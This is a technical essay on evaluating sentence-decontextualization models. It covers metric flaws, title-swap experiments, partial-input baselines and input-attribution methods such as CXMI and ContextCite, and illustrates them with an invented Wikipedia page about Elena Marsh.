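The false sentence gets the best scores. Four of its five added words match the reference, and it deletes the two words it should. The correct sentence loses points because "father", "of" and "Elena" aren't in the reference. The false sentence would also get some credit for Elena's first name if a second reference mentioned her as background.

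Wrong names usually lower the score more than this, because two people on a page seldom share a surname, but their effect on the total is still modest. Deng and colleagues found that rewriting a sentence in this dataset requires adding six words from the context on average. For about 1,700 test sentences, that is roughly 10,000 words. If a model put the wrong two-word name in 100 of these sentences, its recall on added words would be about two points lower than if it had used the right names. Its precision would be about five points lower if it added as few words as T5-11B does, and neither score would show that 100 sentences were about the wrong person.

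SARI figures from different papers may not be comparable either. The usual version also scores the words a system kept, which Choi and colleagues leave out. *Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods* (2018) reports that one simplification system beat another on SARI entirely because of its score for kept words, which is easier to raise by changing little. Scoring of deletions also varies. *EASSE* (2019), which describes software for evaluating simplified sentences, uses F1, although the original proposal specified precision alone. The single SARI figure of 52 that Deng and colleagues give for T5-11B therefore isn't directly comparable with Choi and colleagues' separate scores.

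### What the scores show about T5

These are Choi and colleagues' results on the development set, in percent. For the human row, they compared the annotation of median length with the other annotators' rewrites.

| Output | Sentences edited | Exact match with a reference | Added words: precision / recall | Deleted words: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, unchanged | 0 | 38 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
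| Coreference system | 42 | 39 | 51 / 14 | 34 / 28 |
| T5-Base | 40 | 48 | 67 / 19 | 54 / 32 |
| T5-11B | 59 | 53 | 72 / 30 | 49 / 43 |
| Human | 76 | 45 | 64 / 49 | 61 / 55 |

T5-11B has higher precision on added words than people do, but much lower recall. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of words added relative to the references, which is about 0.42 for T5-11B and 0.77 for people. The model's rewrites were on average 12% longer than the originals, while human rewrites were 24% longer. So T5-11B makes fewer and shorter additions than people do, and annotators also chose most of the words it adds.

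The overall recall of 30% fits the report that T5 leaves some entities unclear, but it doesn't show that the words are missing because T5 relies on the title. The missing words could be names of secondary entities, dates, competitions, optional background or even words from the title itself. Someone with the model's outputs could calculate recall separately for reference words that appear in the title and for those that appear only in the paragraph. Much lower recall for the paragraph words would be better evidence of title reliance.

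Exact match is even less useful for finding omissions. T5-11B scores 53% on it and people score 45%, although human judges preferred the human rewrites. Copying every sentence unchanged scores 38%, because at least one annotator often thought no edit was needed. Choi and colleagues warn that exact match rewards caution and penalizes longer rewrites. They add on their poster that good rewrites are hard to tell from bad ones using standard metrics.

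SARI can differ widely from human judgement, as the results for GPT-3.5 show. Kane and Schubert report that GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 31 for added words and 21 for deleted words, well below T5-11B's test scores of 43 and 47. Yet they judged 74.5% of GPT-3.5's rewrites valid, compared with 87.5% of the human ones. This 13-point gap is close to the 11-point gap that Choi and colleagues found for T5-11B. The judges and samples differed, so this doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. GPT-3.5 edited 91% of sentences, and every unnecessary edit counts against it in SARI, even if the edit is harmless.

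### Why omissions are hard to score

To call something an omission, a coder has to know that the sentence needed the missing words. Annotators often disagreed about this. Their 85% agreement on feasibility sounds high, but they marked only about 12% of evaluation sentences as infeasible. Two people who gave out labels at random in those proportions would agree with probability

0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79.

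Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators achieved:

(0.85 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.29.

This is very close to the 0.30 that Choi and colleagues report. They noticed that some annotators interpreted "stand alone" loosely and consistently tried to rewrite sentences that others marked as infeasible.

Kappa measures agreement on the verdict, not on the edits. The researchers counted an edit as matched only if another annotator's single edit produced the same sentence. Only about a third matched, partly because annotators worded the same clarification differently and partly because they disagreed about what a reader already knows. For example, one annotator might expand "Adler" to "Ruth Adler" while another thinks the surname is enough.

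The training set can't settle such cases because it has only one rewrite per example. If the reference leaves "Adler" unchanged, the annotator may have decided that the name was clear or may have overlooked it, but the model learns to leave it unchanged in either case. A coder looking for omissions should therefore use the development or test set, where each sentence has five annotations. A reasonable rule is to record an omission when at least three annotators clarified the expression and the model did not. If only one or two annotators clarified it, the coder can mark the case as disputed and report it separately.

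SARI gives disputed words less weight, which is sensible for a total score. But this means a model loses few points for leaving out a name that one annotator in four supplied, even if that annotator was the only one to notice a real ambiguity. Deng and colleagues' test of how well GPT-4o finds unclear parts of a sentence has a related limitation. They report that 87.5% of the parts it identified needed rewriting, but not how many unclear parts it missed.

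### Feasibility labels and missed gaps

T5-11B labels about 5% of sentences as infeasible, while people label 12% as infeasible. It therefore tries to rewrite, or passes as already clear, some sentences that people would reject. Its feasibility labels agree with the human ones 89% of the time, only one point more than the 88% it would score by always answering "feasible". The smaller T5-Base labels too many sentences infeasible, at 20%, and agrees with the human labels 77% of the time.

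A title-reliant model might rewrite sentences it should label infeasible, because it can always add words from the title. For the sentence about metals from the thermodynamic temperature page, it could write "In thermodynamic temperature, the metals' ratios are even greater", but a reader still wouldn't know what the ratios compare. A simpler explanation for the label's low rate of use is that only 9% of training examples are infeasible and annotators often disagreed about them, so a model loses little by rarely using it. A coder who finds a rewrite of an infeasible sentence should check whether the model added anything besides words from the title.

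These accuracy figures don't cover missed gaps. Choi and colleagues count a sentence that needs no edits as feasible, so a model that wrongly leaves "Elena Marsh edited Adler's papers" unchanged is still scored as correct on feasibility. The human evaluation couldn't catch the error either, because it included only sentences that the model had edited. Finding missed gaps requires a separate sample of sentences that the model left unchanged.

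That sample could matter a lot in practice. When Choi and colleagues used T5-11B to prepare 868,000 Wikipedia sentences for a search system, it labeled about 40% of them as infeasible or already clear, so roughly 350,000 sentences went into the system unchanged. The researchers put the page title in front of every passage, which would often identify the main entity for a reader but would not identify "Adler".

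## Testing a model by removing or replacing the title

A title swap tests whether the title caused a model's errors by changing the title, leaving the paragraph as it is, and comparing the rewrites. This is more direct than counting errors, which doesn't show their cause.

No one, including Choi and colleagues, appears to have published a test of a decontextualization model with the title removed or replaced. But researchers have run similar tests on other language tasks, and the procedure below adapts their designs.

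### Choosing the sentences

The test needs sentences whose paragraph settles the referent, so that a good model can do without the title. To collect them:

1. Take sentences from pages that the model did not see in training.
2. Keep those with a pronoun, partial name or description whose referent has its full name in the paragraph.
3. Of these, keep the ones whose paragraph also mentions a competing entity that would fit the same expression, such as another woman if the pronoun is "she".
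4. Show the paragraph without its title to at least two people, and ask them who or what the expression refers to. Drop the sentence if they disagree.
5. Split the remaining sentences by whether the referent is the page's main entity or a secondary one.

On the invented page about Elena Marsh, "She was buried in Graz" qualifies. "Marsh joined Ruth Adler's laboratory in Vienna in 1929" doesn't, because a model needs the title to fill in Marsh's first name.

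A tester who wants 200 sentences about secondary entities may not find enough in Choi and colleagues' development and test sets and have to collect some from other Wikipedia pages. The two sets together have 3,890 sentences, of which perhaps 1,600 involve a pronoun or noun phrase swap. If a fifth of those swaps referred to secondary entities, there would be about 320 candidates before the tester checked for full names and competitors.

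### Five versions of each input

The model then rewrites each sentence five times. The target sentence and section titles stay the same throughout. For the sentence about the burial, the versions are:

| Version | Page title | Text around the target | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True title | Elena Marsh | Whole paragraph | Normal performance |
| No title | None | Whole paragraph | Whether the model can work from the paragraph |
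| Title alone | Elena Marsh | None | How often the model inserts the title without evidence |
| Unrelated title | Clara Whitfield | Whole paragraph | Whether the model inserts a name that the paragraph never mentions |
| Competing title | Ruth Adler | Whole paragraph | Whether the title changes the choice between two people |

The correct output is "Ruth Adler was buried in Graz" whenever the model has the paragraph. The title alone doesn't identify the woman, so a model given only the title should label the sentence infeasible.

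Removing the title is the simplest change, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Every example used to train T5 had a title, so the model may do badly without one just because the input is unfamiliar. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject deletion for this reason in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replace part of the input with the same part of another example, which keeps the usual format. Substituting an unrelated title applies their method here. The new title should name the same type of thing as the true title, because a model could easily ignore the name of a bridge when the sentence refers to a woman. The title-alone version is also unfamiliar, since Choi and colleagues left one-sentence paragraphs out of their data.

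A developer could avoid the problem by training a new model without titles, but this measures how much useful information titles contain, as Parikh and colleagues' comparison on ToTTo did, and not how the original model uses them. *Context-Based Quotation Recommendation* (2020) describes new models trained to recommend quotations for an article without using its title. They scored between 0.7 and 2.0 points lower, depending on the measure. Cutting the text before the quotation from 100 tokens to 10 lowered scores by between 2.7 and 9.0 points.

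A model may also rely on the title when it has one and do nearly as well without it. *ForeCite* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often other researchers will cite a paper. After earlier signs that the model relied on titles and abstracts, its developers removed all the title words, and the correlation between predicted and actual citations fell only from 0.787 to 0.782. They suggest that the model relied on titles because they were convenient, not because they were necessary. Similarly, a rewriting model that does well without titles could still choose the wrong name when a title suggests it.

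### What a title-only result can show

The title-alone version resembles a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each input. Many of these baselines come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. Elazar and colleagues' best model without the premise was right 61.7% of the time on MNLI, a large dataset for this task. Always giving the most common answer would score 35.4%, so the hypotheses evidently contain clues to the answer.

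Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that it is premature to doubt models that receive both sentences because of such results, as researchers often have. They argue that a model that could answer from one sentence may still learn to use both. To test this, they took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model answered correctly and edited the context to change the right answer, leaving the other sentence alone. A model that ignored the context would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

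On the 600 edited examples, a model trained on whole inputs gave the new correct answer about 74% of the time, compared with 91% and 82% accuracy on the two original test sets. The model clearly used the context in most cases. The paper describes accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for one of the eight kinds of edit.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warned that when a partial-input baseline fails, the data may still contain a shortcut that depends on two parts of the input together. They demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the answer. They also found such a shortcut in real data. Adding the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although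 that noun would seem useless to a person.

If a decontextualization model does well when given the title without the paragraph, the title often supplies the right name. The model may still use the paragraph when it has one. Poor results with the title alone don't rule out a shortcut. For example, a model might insert the title whenever the same name appears in the previous sentence, which it could do only when given the paragraph.

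Elazar and colleagues tested models trained on whole inputs by replacing one part of each input with the same part of a random example. They used only cases in which the model had found a relation between the two original parts, such as a premise that makes a hypothesis true. Since random pairs are nearly always unrelated, the model should change its answer, and its attentiveness is the share of answers that change.

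The results varied by dataset. Fine-tuned models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, another inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI. On three reading comprehension datasets, models given only partial inputs did 32 to 71 points better than always guessing the most common answer, yet models given whole inputs were still more than 95% attentive. A strong cue in the data therefore doesn't reliably show whether a particular model depends on it, and Srikanth and Rudinger's more favorable result doesn't hold for every dataset.

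Attentiveness can also depend on the prompt. GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI was 92.9% with no examples in the prompt but 62.0% with nine, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. Anyone testing a model that rewrites sentences from a prompt should therefore use the exact prompt they plan to use in practice.

### Scoring the outputs

The main score is the share of rewrites that name the right referent. A coder should also record whether each wrong rewrite names the entity in the title, names something else, or leaves the reference unclear. It is best if the coder doesn't know which version of the title the model was given, because knowing might lead them to look harder for the expected mistake.

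An exact text match is a useful first check, but it misses other correct wordings. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, where they replaced names in passages and checked which answers models gave. In one part of the study, they replaced a name with another name for the same thing, then read 40 of the answers that their exact-match rule had counted as neither name. Of those, 40% were versions of the old name. A coder should accept "Adler" or "the laboratory's founder, Ruth Adler" if the wording makes clear who is meant.

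Matching can also accept an incorrect rewrite. "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz, near Ruth Adler" contains the right name but attributes the burial to the wrong woman. Someone should read every output that contains both names.

Longpre and colleagues summarize their results with a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

A version of the memorization ratio for titles would divide the number of rewrites that wrongly name the title's entity by that number plus the number of correct rewrites. This would leave out unclear rewrites, the error that Choi and colleagues noticed. Longpre and colleagues' ratio similarly leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. In their data, a model that could only copy answers from the passage had a negligible memorization ratio, but it gave such answers at least 15% of the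 time on questions it had answered correctly before the substitution.

Both kinds of failure lower accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. Its test moves one cue within a record of the agent's actions and leaves the error in place. Measuring accuracy as well as changed answers reveals models that depend on the cue without simply following it.

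### A worked example

Suppose that a tester has 200 sentences about main entities and 200 about secondary ones, and compares the true titles with the competing ones. These are the invented numbers of correct rewrites:

| Referent | True title | Competing title |
|---|---|---|
| Main entity | 190 of 200 (title agrees with paragraph) | 126 of 200 (title conflicts) |
| Secondary entity | 130 of 200 (title conflicts) | 188 of 200 (title agrees) |

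With true titles, the model gets 95% of sentences about the main entity right but only 65% of those about secondary entities. The gap could come from title reliance, or sentences about secondary entities might just be harder. Their referents may be farther away in the paragraph, or the evidence may be more complicated.

The swap separates these explanations because each sentence appears once with a title that agrees with the paragraph and once with a title that conflicts with it. The model gets (190 + 188)/400 = 94.5% right when they agree and (126 + 130)/400 = 64% right when they conflict. The gap is 30.5 points. It is also the average of the changes within the two groups:

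½ × [(95 − 63) + (94 − 65)] = 30.5 points.

A sentence's own difficulty affects both of its rewrites, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the model would still get 190 main-entity sentences and 130 others right after the title swap, and its accuracy would be 80% under both agreement and conflict. The results with true titles would be identical, but the gap between agreement and conflict would be zero.

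The cancellation is less exact if the title affects one group more than the other. For example, a model might resolve some main-entity sentences so easily that no title could mislead it. The tester should therefore report the change in each group as well as the average. Here the changes are similar, at 32 and 29 points.

The tester should also look at the kinds of errors. The model makes 144 errors when the title conflicts with the paragraph. If 40 of them name the title's entity and 104 leave the reference unclear, the title version of the memorization ratio is 40/(40 + 256) = 14%. This is much lower than the 36% error rate because it leaves out the 104 unclear references, which the title also affected.

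### Putting an interval on the gap

Since the same sentences appear in both conditions, the uncertainty depends on how many change between right and wrong. Let n be the number of sentences, b the number that the model gets right only when the title agrees, and c the number it gets right only when the title conflicts. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}.

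In the example, b − c must be 378 − 256 = 122. If b is 132 and c is 10, the margin is 5.0 points, so the interval runs from 25.5 to 35.5. The totals alone would give a similar answer, because the model gets only 22 sentences wrong when the title agrees. That means c can't be more than 22, and the margin must be between 4.5 and 5.6 points.

This formula assumes that the sentences are independent, but two sentences from one page may share the same confusing names, and Choi and colleagues often took two from each page. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole documents. For a title swap, the tester would randomly draw as many pages as in the original sample, with replacement, and recalculate the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Using only one sentence from each page is simpler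 but requires more pages.

### Swapped titles that don't fit the page

Replacing the title can make a page read strangely. Wikipedia articles often refer to their subject by surname and introduce other people by their full names. If the page about Elena Marsh is retitled "Ruth Adler", after another woman it mentions, the text still calls Marsh by her surname and introduces Adler by her full name. A model might do worse on such a page because the text is odd, not because the model tends to choose the name in the title.

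The two-by-two design removes part of this problem. Suppose any competing title lowers accuracy by five points because the page no longer fits together. This makes the change five points larger for main-entity sentences and five points smaller for the others, so the average stays the same. But if the mismatch affects one group more, the average will still be biased.

It is therefore worth having people check the swapped pages. Elazar and colleagues examined 50 random pairs from each dataset and found that the right answer changed in 92% to 100% of them. They left out another dataset, SNLI, because their assumption that the answer would change held for only 70% of the pairs. SNLI's sentences come from image captions about similar men, women and children, so random pairs often seemed to describe the same person.

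Longpre and colleagues also had people check their passages. When the new name came from the same dataset and was of the same type, 84% of the replacements read fluently, compared with 98% of the original names. People found the intended answer in 82% of the changed passages and 91% of the originals. Careful substitution evidently makes some passages harder even for people.

When the title is swapped, people should also read the changed page and say who the target sentence is about. If they sometimes choose the competing entity too, the paragraph may not settle the referent. It is best to compare how much the swap changes the model's answers with how much it changes people's answers, since even an ideal reader gives the title some weight.

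### Names the model already knows

Swapping the titles of pages about famous people could make a model seem to rely on titles less than it does. The model may have learned in earlier training where a famous scientist was buried, so it can identify her from a sentence about her burial despite a misleading title, without using the rest of the paragraph.

Longpre and colleagues show that a model's memory can outweigh the passage it is given. For questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, they replaced the answer everywhere in the passage. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. In one example, they changed the passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany".

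They trained T5, the same type of model that Choi and colleagues used, on Natural Questions. It seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and something else in the remaining cases. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but only 1.5% on development questions whose answers had not appeared in training. This difference is a good reason to choose unfamiliar pages for a title swap.

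T5 relied more on memory as it grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights, with its memorization ratio on familiar answers rising from under 15% to at least 50%. The largest T5 is the same size as Choi and colleagues' best model. On familiar questions, T5 was also more likely to answer with a substitute name if it belonged to a more popular person, as measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. Main entities may be more famous than the other people on their pages, so their names could influence a model more when used as titles.

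A fact's popularity alone may not predict whether a model will keep its original answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) tests whether a passage could get models to change an answer. It was harder to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and these two properties predicted the outcome better than popularity did.

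A tester can reduce the influence of memory by inventing names and using them consistently in the title, paragraph and target sentence. Tighidet and colleagues took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. They checked that the new names did not exist and used rules to keep the text consistent, such as requiring casualties to add up to the stated total. An AI system drafted the annotations, but people corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

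All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 10.2. The largest reported drop, on one type of question, was 15.7 points. But when models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so familiar names seem to help them reason in some way other than by letting them recall the answer.

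Invented names may lower a rewriting model's overall accuracy, but this need not distort the gap in accuracy between two titles, since the tester compares the same invented page under both. Tighidet and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for using different questions for its real and invented texts, because the difference in questions could explain the whole reported effect.

Studies of newer models have had mixed results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models followed the context 96% of the time when it was fluent and contradicted their knowledge. The preprint attributes the difference from Longpre and colleagues' results to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a study in which GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on the context, and its accuracy on tasks that required its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when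 the context contained a plausible falsehood.

These results concern conflicts between a model's memory and its input. They don't directly predict the outcome of a title swap, because the title and paragraph are both part of the input. A model could follow its input faithfully and still give too much weight to the title.

### Changing the paragraph instead

A complementary test keeps the true title and edits the paragraph so that a pronoun refers to someone else. On the page about Elena Marsh, "Adler had founded it in 1921 and died there in 1934" could become "Adler had founded it in 1921, and Marsh died there in 1934". The correct rewrite of "She was buried in Graz" would then name Elena Marsh instead of Adler. A model that names Marsh in both versions gets the edited one right but hasn't used the wording that distinguishes them.

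In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend this approach for language datasets in general. A contrast set consists of small edits to a test example, usually ones that change the right answer. Experts write the edits without looking at a model's mistakes, so the set doesn't just reflect one model's weaknesses. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and for most, each edit took one to three minutes. The models they tested scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the original tests.

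The most relevant dataset is Quoref, whose questions require a reader to work out what expressions refer to. In one passage, the secret agent Matt Helm must stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". In the edited version, Helm must stop him "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the gadgets now belong to Tung-Tze. A model's F1 fell from 70.5 on the original test to 55.4 on the edited questions. People's scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the edited questions were probably harder.

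Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. For Quoref it was only 29.9%. Consistency is a useful measure for rewriting because a model that always chooses the name in the title can't get both versions of the burial sentence right.

### When to clear a model

The tester should decide before the experiment how large a gap would matter. Suppose the limit is five points. If a model gets 376 of the 400 sentences right when the title agrees and 370 right when it conflicts, the gap is 1.5 points. If 14 of those sentences are right only when the title agrees and 8 only when it conflicts, the margin of error is 2.3 points, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.8. The whole interval is below the limit, so the model passes. The same gap with a margin of 10 points would not be enough, because the true gap could be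 well over five points.

A small gap in accuracy between agreement and conflict means little unless accuracy is also high. A model that leaves every sentence unchanged has a gap of zero because it never names the right referent. Opposite changes can also cancel out. In a test of 400 sentences, if 60 are right only when the title agrees and another 60 only when it conflicts, the gap is zero even though the title affected 30% of the results.

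The tester can check whether the model is simply unstable by replacing "Elena Marsh" with another form of her name, such as "Elena M. Marsh", which should not change which person the rewrite names. Longpre and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing answers in their passages with other names for the same things. T5 gave neither the original name nor the replacement at least 15% of the time. If harmless changes to the title cause as many new errors as competing titles do, the problem is instability more than a preference for whatever the title names.

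A title swap can reveal that a model relies on the title, but a pass can't confirm that it never does, because nobody can try every possible input. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which they say have only negative predictive power. A title swap can also miss an influence too weak to change the chosen name, which measures based on the model's probabilities might detect. A model that passes with people's names could still attach the wrong festival, competition or date to a sentence, so a developer who needs those to be right has to test them separately.

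## Measuring how much each part of the input contributes

A title swap requires many sentences whose referents people have already identified. Often a tester has just one rewrite and no correct answer to compare it with, but can still remove part of the model's input and measure how much less likely the model is to write the same words.

This helps in cases like the football example, where the model could have taken "FIFA World Cup" from either the title or the paragraph.

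### The change in probability when a part is removed

A model that writes one token at a time can also assign a probability to a supplied text. A tester can therefore keep the rewrite fixed, delete the title from the input, and measure how far the probability of the rewrite falls.

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used this idea to find out whether translation systems use the sentences around the one they are translating. Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), compares the probability of a human translation y of a sentence x with and without the context C. Over N sentences it is

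CXMI = (1/N) × Σ log [p(y | x, C) / p(y | x)].

For a single rewrite, y is the model's own output, and the tester can remove the title and the paragraph separately. If s is the target sentence, t the title and c the rest of the paragraph, then

title contribution = log₂ [p(y | s, t, c) / p(y | s, c)]

paragraph contribution = log₂ [p(y | s, t, c) / p(y | s, t)].

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the probability. A negative value means the part made the output less likely. Earlier work has also split up the measure like this. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) reports separate values for preceding sentences, speaker information and scene information, and *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends CXMI to single sentences and words.

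Suppose a model gives "in the FIFA World Cup" a probability of 0.60 on the full input, 0.15 without the title and 0.30 without the paragraph. The title contributes log₂(0.60/0.15) = 2 bits, and the paragraph contributes log₂(0.60/0.30) = 1 bit.

It is best to score only the words the model inserted, conditioned on the feasibility label and the words before them. The rest of the sentence is mostly copied, and changes in its probability would make the result less clear.

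Fernandes and colleagues checked CXMI against test sets in which a system has to choose between a correct and an incorrect translation. They asked whether CXMI was higher for examples that the system got right only with context. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent French word choice. These are fairly weak, partly because context can change a probability without changing the choice. CXMI is therefore more reliable when averaged over many sentences than when applied to a single one.

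Deleting a title can also give the model a kind of input it never saw in training. Fernandes and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single model to translate with varying amounts of context, including none. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), attribution is faithful only if developers trained the model on the kind of altered input that the method uses, or explicitly regularized it for such input. Choi and colleagues' T5 doesn't meet this condition, so it is again better to substitute several unrelated titles and average the results than to delete the title.

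### When the title and paragraph repeat each other

To measure how much the title and paragraph contribute together in the football example, the tester has to remove both. If the phrase then has a probability of 0.01, the joint contribution is log₂(0.60/0.01) = 5.9 bits, which is more than the 3 bits from adding the two separate contributions.

The missing 2.9 bits come from overlap between the title and the paragraph. If the tester removes either one, the model can still find "FIFA World Cup" in the other. With more overlap, removing either part might lower the probability only from 0.60 to 0.58. Each part would then seem to contribute 0.05 bits, and a tester who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

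The sum can also be too large. If the model needs both parts to produce a phrase, removing either one takes away the whole benefit, which the sum then counts twice. A tester should therefore always score four versions of the input: both parts, each part alone, and neither.

### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

A paragraph has several sentences, and it is useful to know which of them mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that works as follows:

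1. Split the input into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make random versions of the input, keeping each part with probability ½.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p of the original output and convert it to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)].
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts are present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets the weights of unimportant parts to zero.
5. Use each part's weight as its score.

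The method needs only a few versions of the input because an output usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

The football example has only two parts, so a tester can use all four versions. Without LASSO's penalty, the fit gives the title a weight of 2.9 and the paragraph 2.1. Each weight is the average of the part's effects with and without the other part.

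| Input besides the target sentence | Actual probability | Log-odds | Probability from the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and paragraph | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Paragraph only | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.11 |
| Title only | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.01 |

The linear model fits imperfectly because it assumes that the title always has the same effect on the log-odds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when many parts of the input contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few versions of the input with parts deleted and checking whether the scores predict the log-odds for those versions. A rewriting model's input is often short enough to test every combination of parts instead of a sample, since a title and six sentences have only 128 combinations.

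Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. They measured how far the output's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted which random deletions would have larger effects. Using 32 versions of the input, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. It predicted the effects of deletions less well when the parts were single words.

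These tests judge a deletion method by further deletions. The researchers also ran one in which they knew the cause of the output, because they had planted text in an article that changed the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases for Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3-mini it did so in 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks and 85% of a small set of computer-generated ones. (The paper's main text gives over 95% for both kinds of attack, but its appendix has these lower figures.)

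The most serious limitation for rewriting is that deleting a sentence can change what a pronoun refers to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

The same thing happens on the invented page about Elena Marsh. Without the sentence about Adler's death, the paragraph reads "Marsh joined Ruth Adler's laboratory in Vienna in 1929. She was buried in Graz", and most readers would take "She" to be Marsh. If a model writes "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz", the sentence about Adler's death is evidence against that rewrite and should have a clearly negative score. A score near zero would suggest that the model did not use the sentence.

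### Finding the words that depend on context

ContextCite starts from an output that the tester has chosen to examine. PECoRe, which Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) present in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, also finds which output words to examine:

1. The model translates a sentence with its context.
2. The program feeds the same translation to the model without the context and compares the model's predictions at each word.
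3. It flags words where the predictions differ unusually strongly, for example by more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average.
4. For each flagged word, it finds the word the model would have chosen without the context.
5. It scores each context word by how strongly it affects the difference between the two settings, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

In one PECoRe example, a translation error closely resembles picking the wrong main entity. An English text describes how a "mob of market women" forced the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and continues with "they traveled back". The correct French pronoun for the royal pair is the masculine "ils". The model produced "ils" without the context but the feminine "elles" with it, and PECoRe traced the change to the market women.

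Sarti and colleagues evaluated the method on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the clues to them. In one set, the larger of two related models chose the right pronoun in 83% of the translations. It needed the context to do so in 58% and was right without it in the other 25%, for instance because it tends to choose masculine pronouns. A rewriting model could similarly name the right person just because it always uses the title.

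Comparing the model's full set of predictions at step 2 worked as well as comparing the probability of the chosen word, or better. Some apparent mistakes were real effects that the annotators hadn't been looking for, such as the choice between formal and informal "you". But results varied widely between examples, and tracing the clues became less accurate when the program also had to find the context-dependent words itself. (Anyone who reuses the paper's formula for single-word CXMI should note that its sign is the reverse of Fernandes and colleagues'.)

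This evaluation measures plausibility, which is agreement with people's explanations. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what the model did. For a title-reliant model, a faithful explanation should differ from people's, since it would highlight the title where they highlight the paragraph.

### Attention and gradients

Attention weights take little extra computation to obtain because a Transformer calculates them anyway. Researchers disagree about whether they explain the model's outputs. Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* drew a reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Part of the difficulty is that a weight shows where information could flow, but not whether that information favored one output word over another. Sarti and colleagues point out that attention scores don't depend on the predicted word. A high weight on the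 title could mean that the model copied the name from it or that the title made the model less likely to output the name.

In the pronoun test by Webster and colleagues, the best of the 48 attention heads in the model's encoder scored 55.0 F1 on the development set, while the researchers' grammatical-role rule scored 65.2. Most of the other heads scored around 46, and combining several heads raised the score only to 56.2.

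The best head contained some information that the grammatical rule did not, since it was right in about 45% of the cases where the rule was wrong. But it differed from model to model, and the researchers needed labeled examples to find it. Sarti and colleagues had the same problem, and their best head for each dataset lost more accuracy than any other method when PECoRe had to find the context-dependent words itself. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

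Gradients measure how much the output's probability would change if the numbers representing an input word changed very slightly. Unlike attention weights, they depend on the output word. Sarti and colleagues found that gradients based on the difference between two settings were among the most reliable ways to trace clues. But gradients don't measure the effect of deleting a word. If a model gives a name a probability near 1, slight changes to the title may have no effect, even though removing the title would change the answer.

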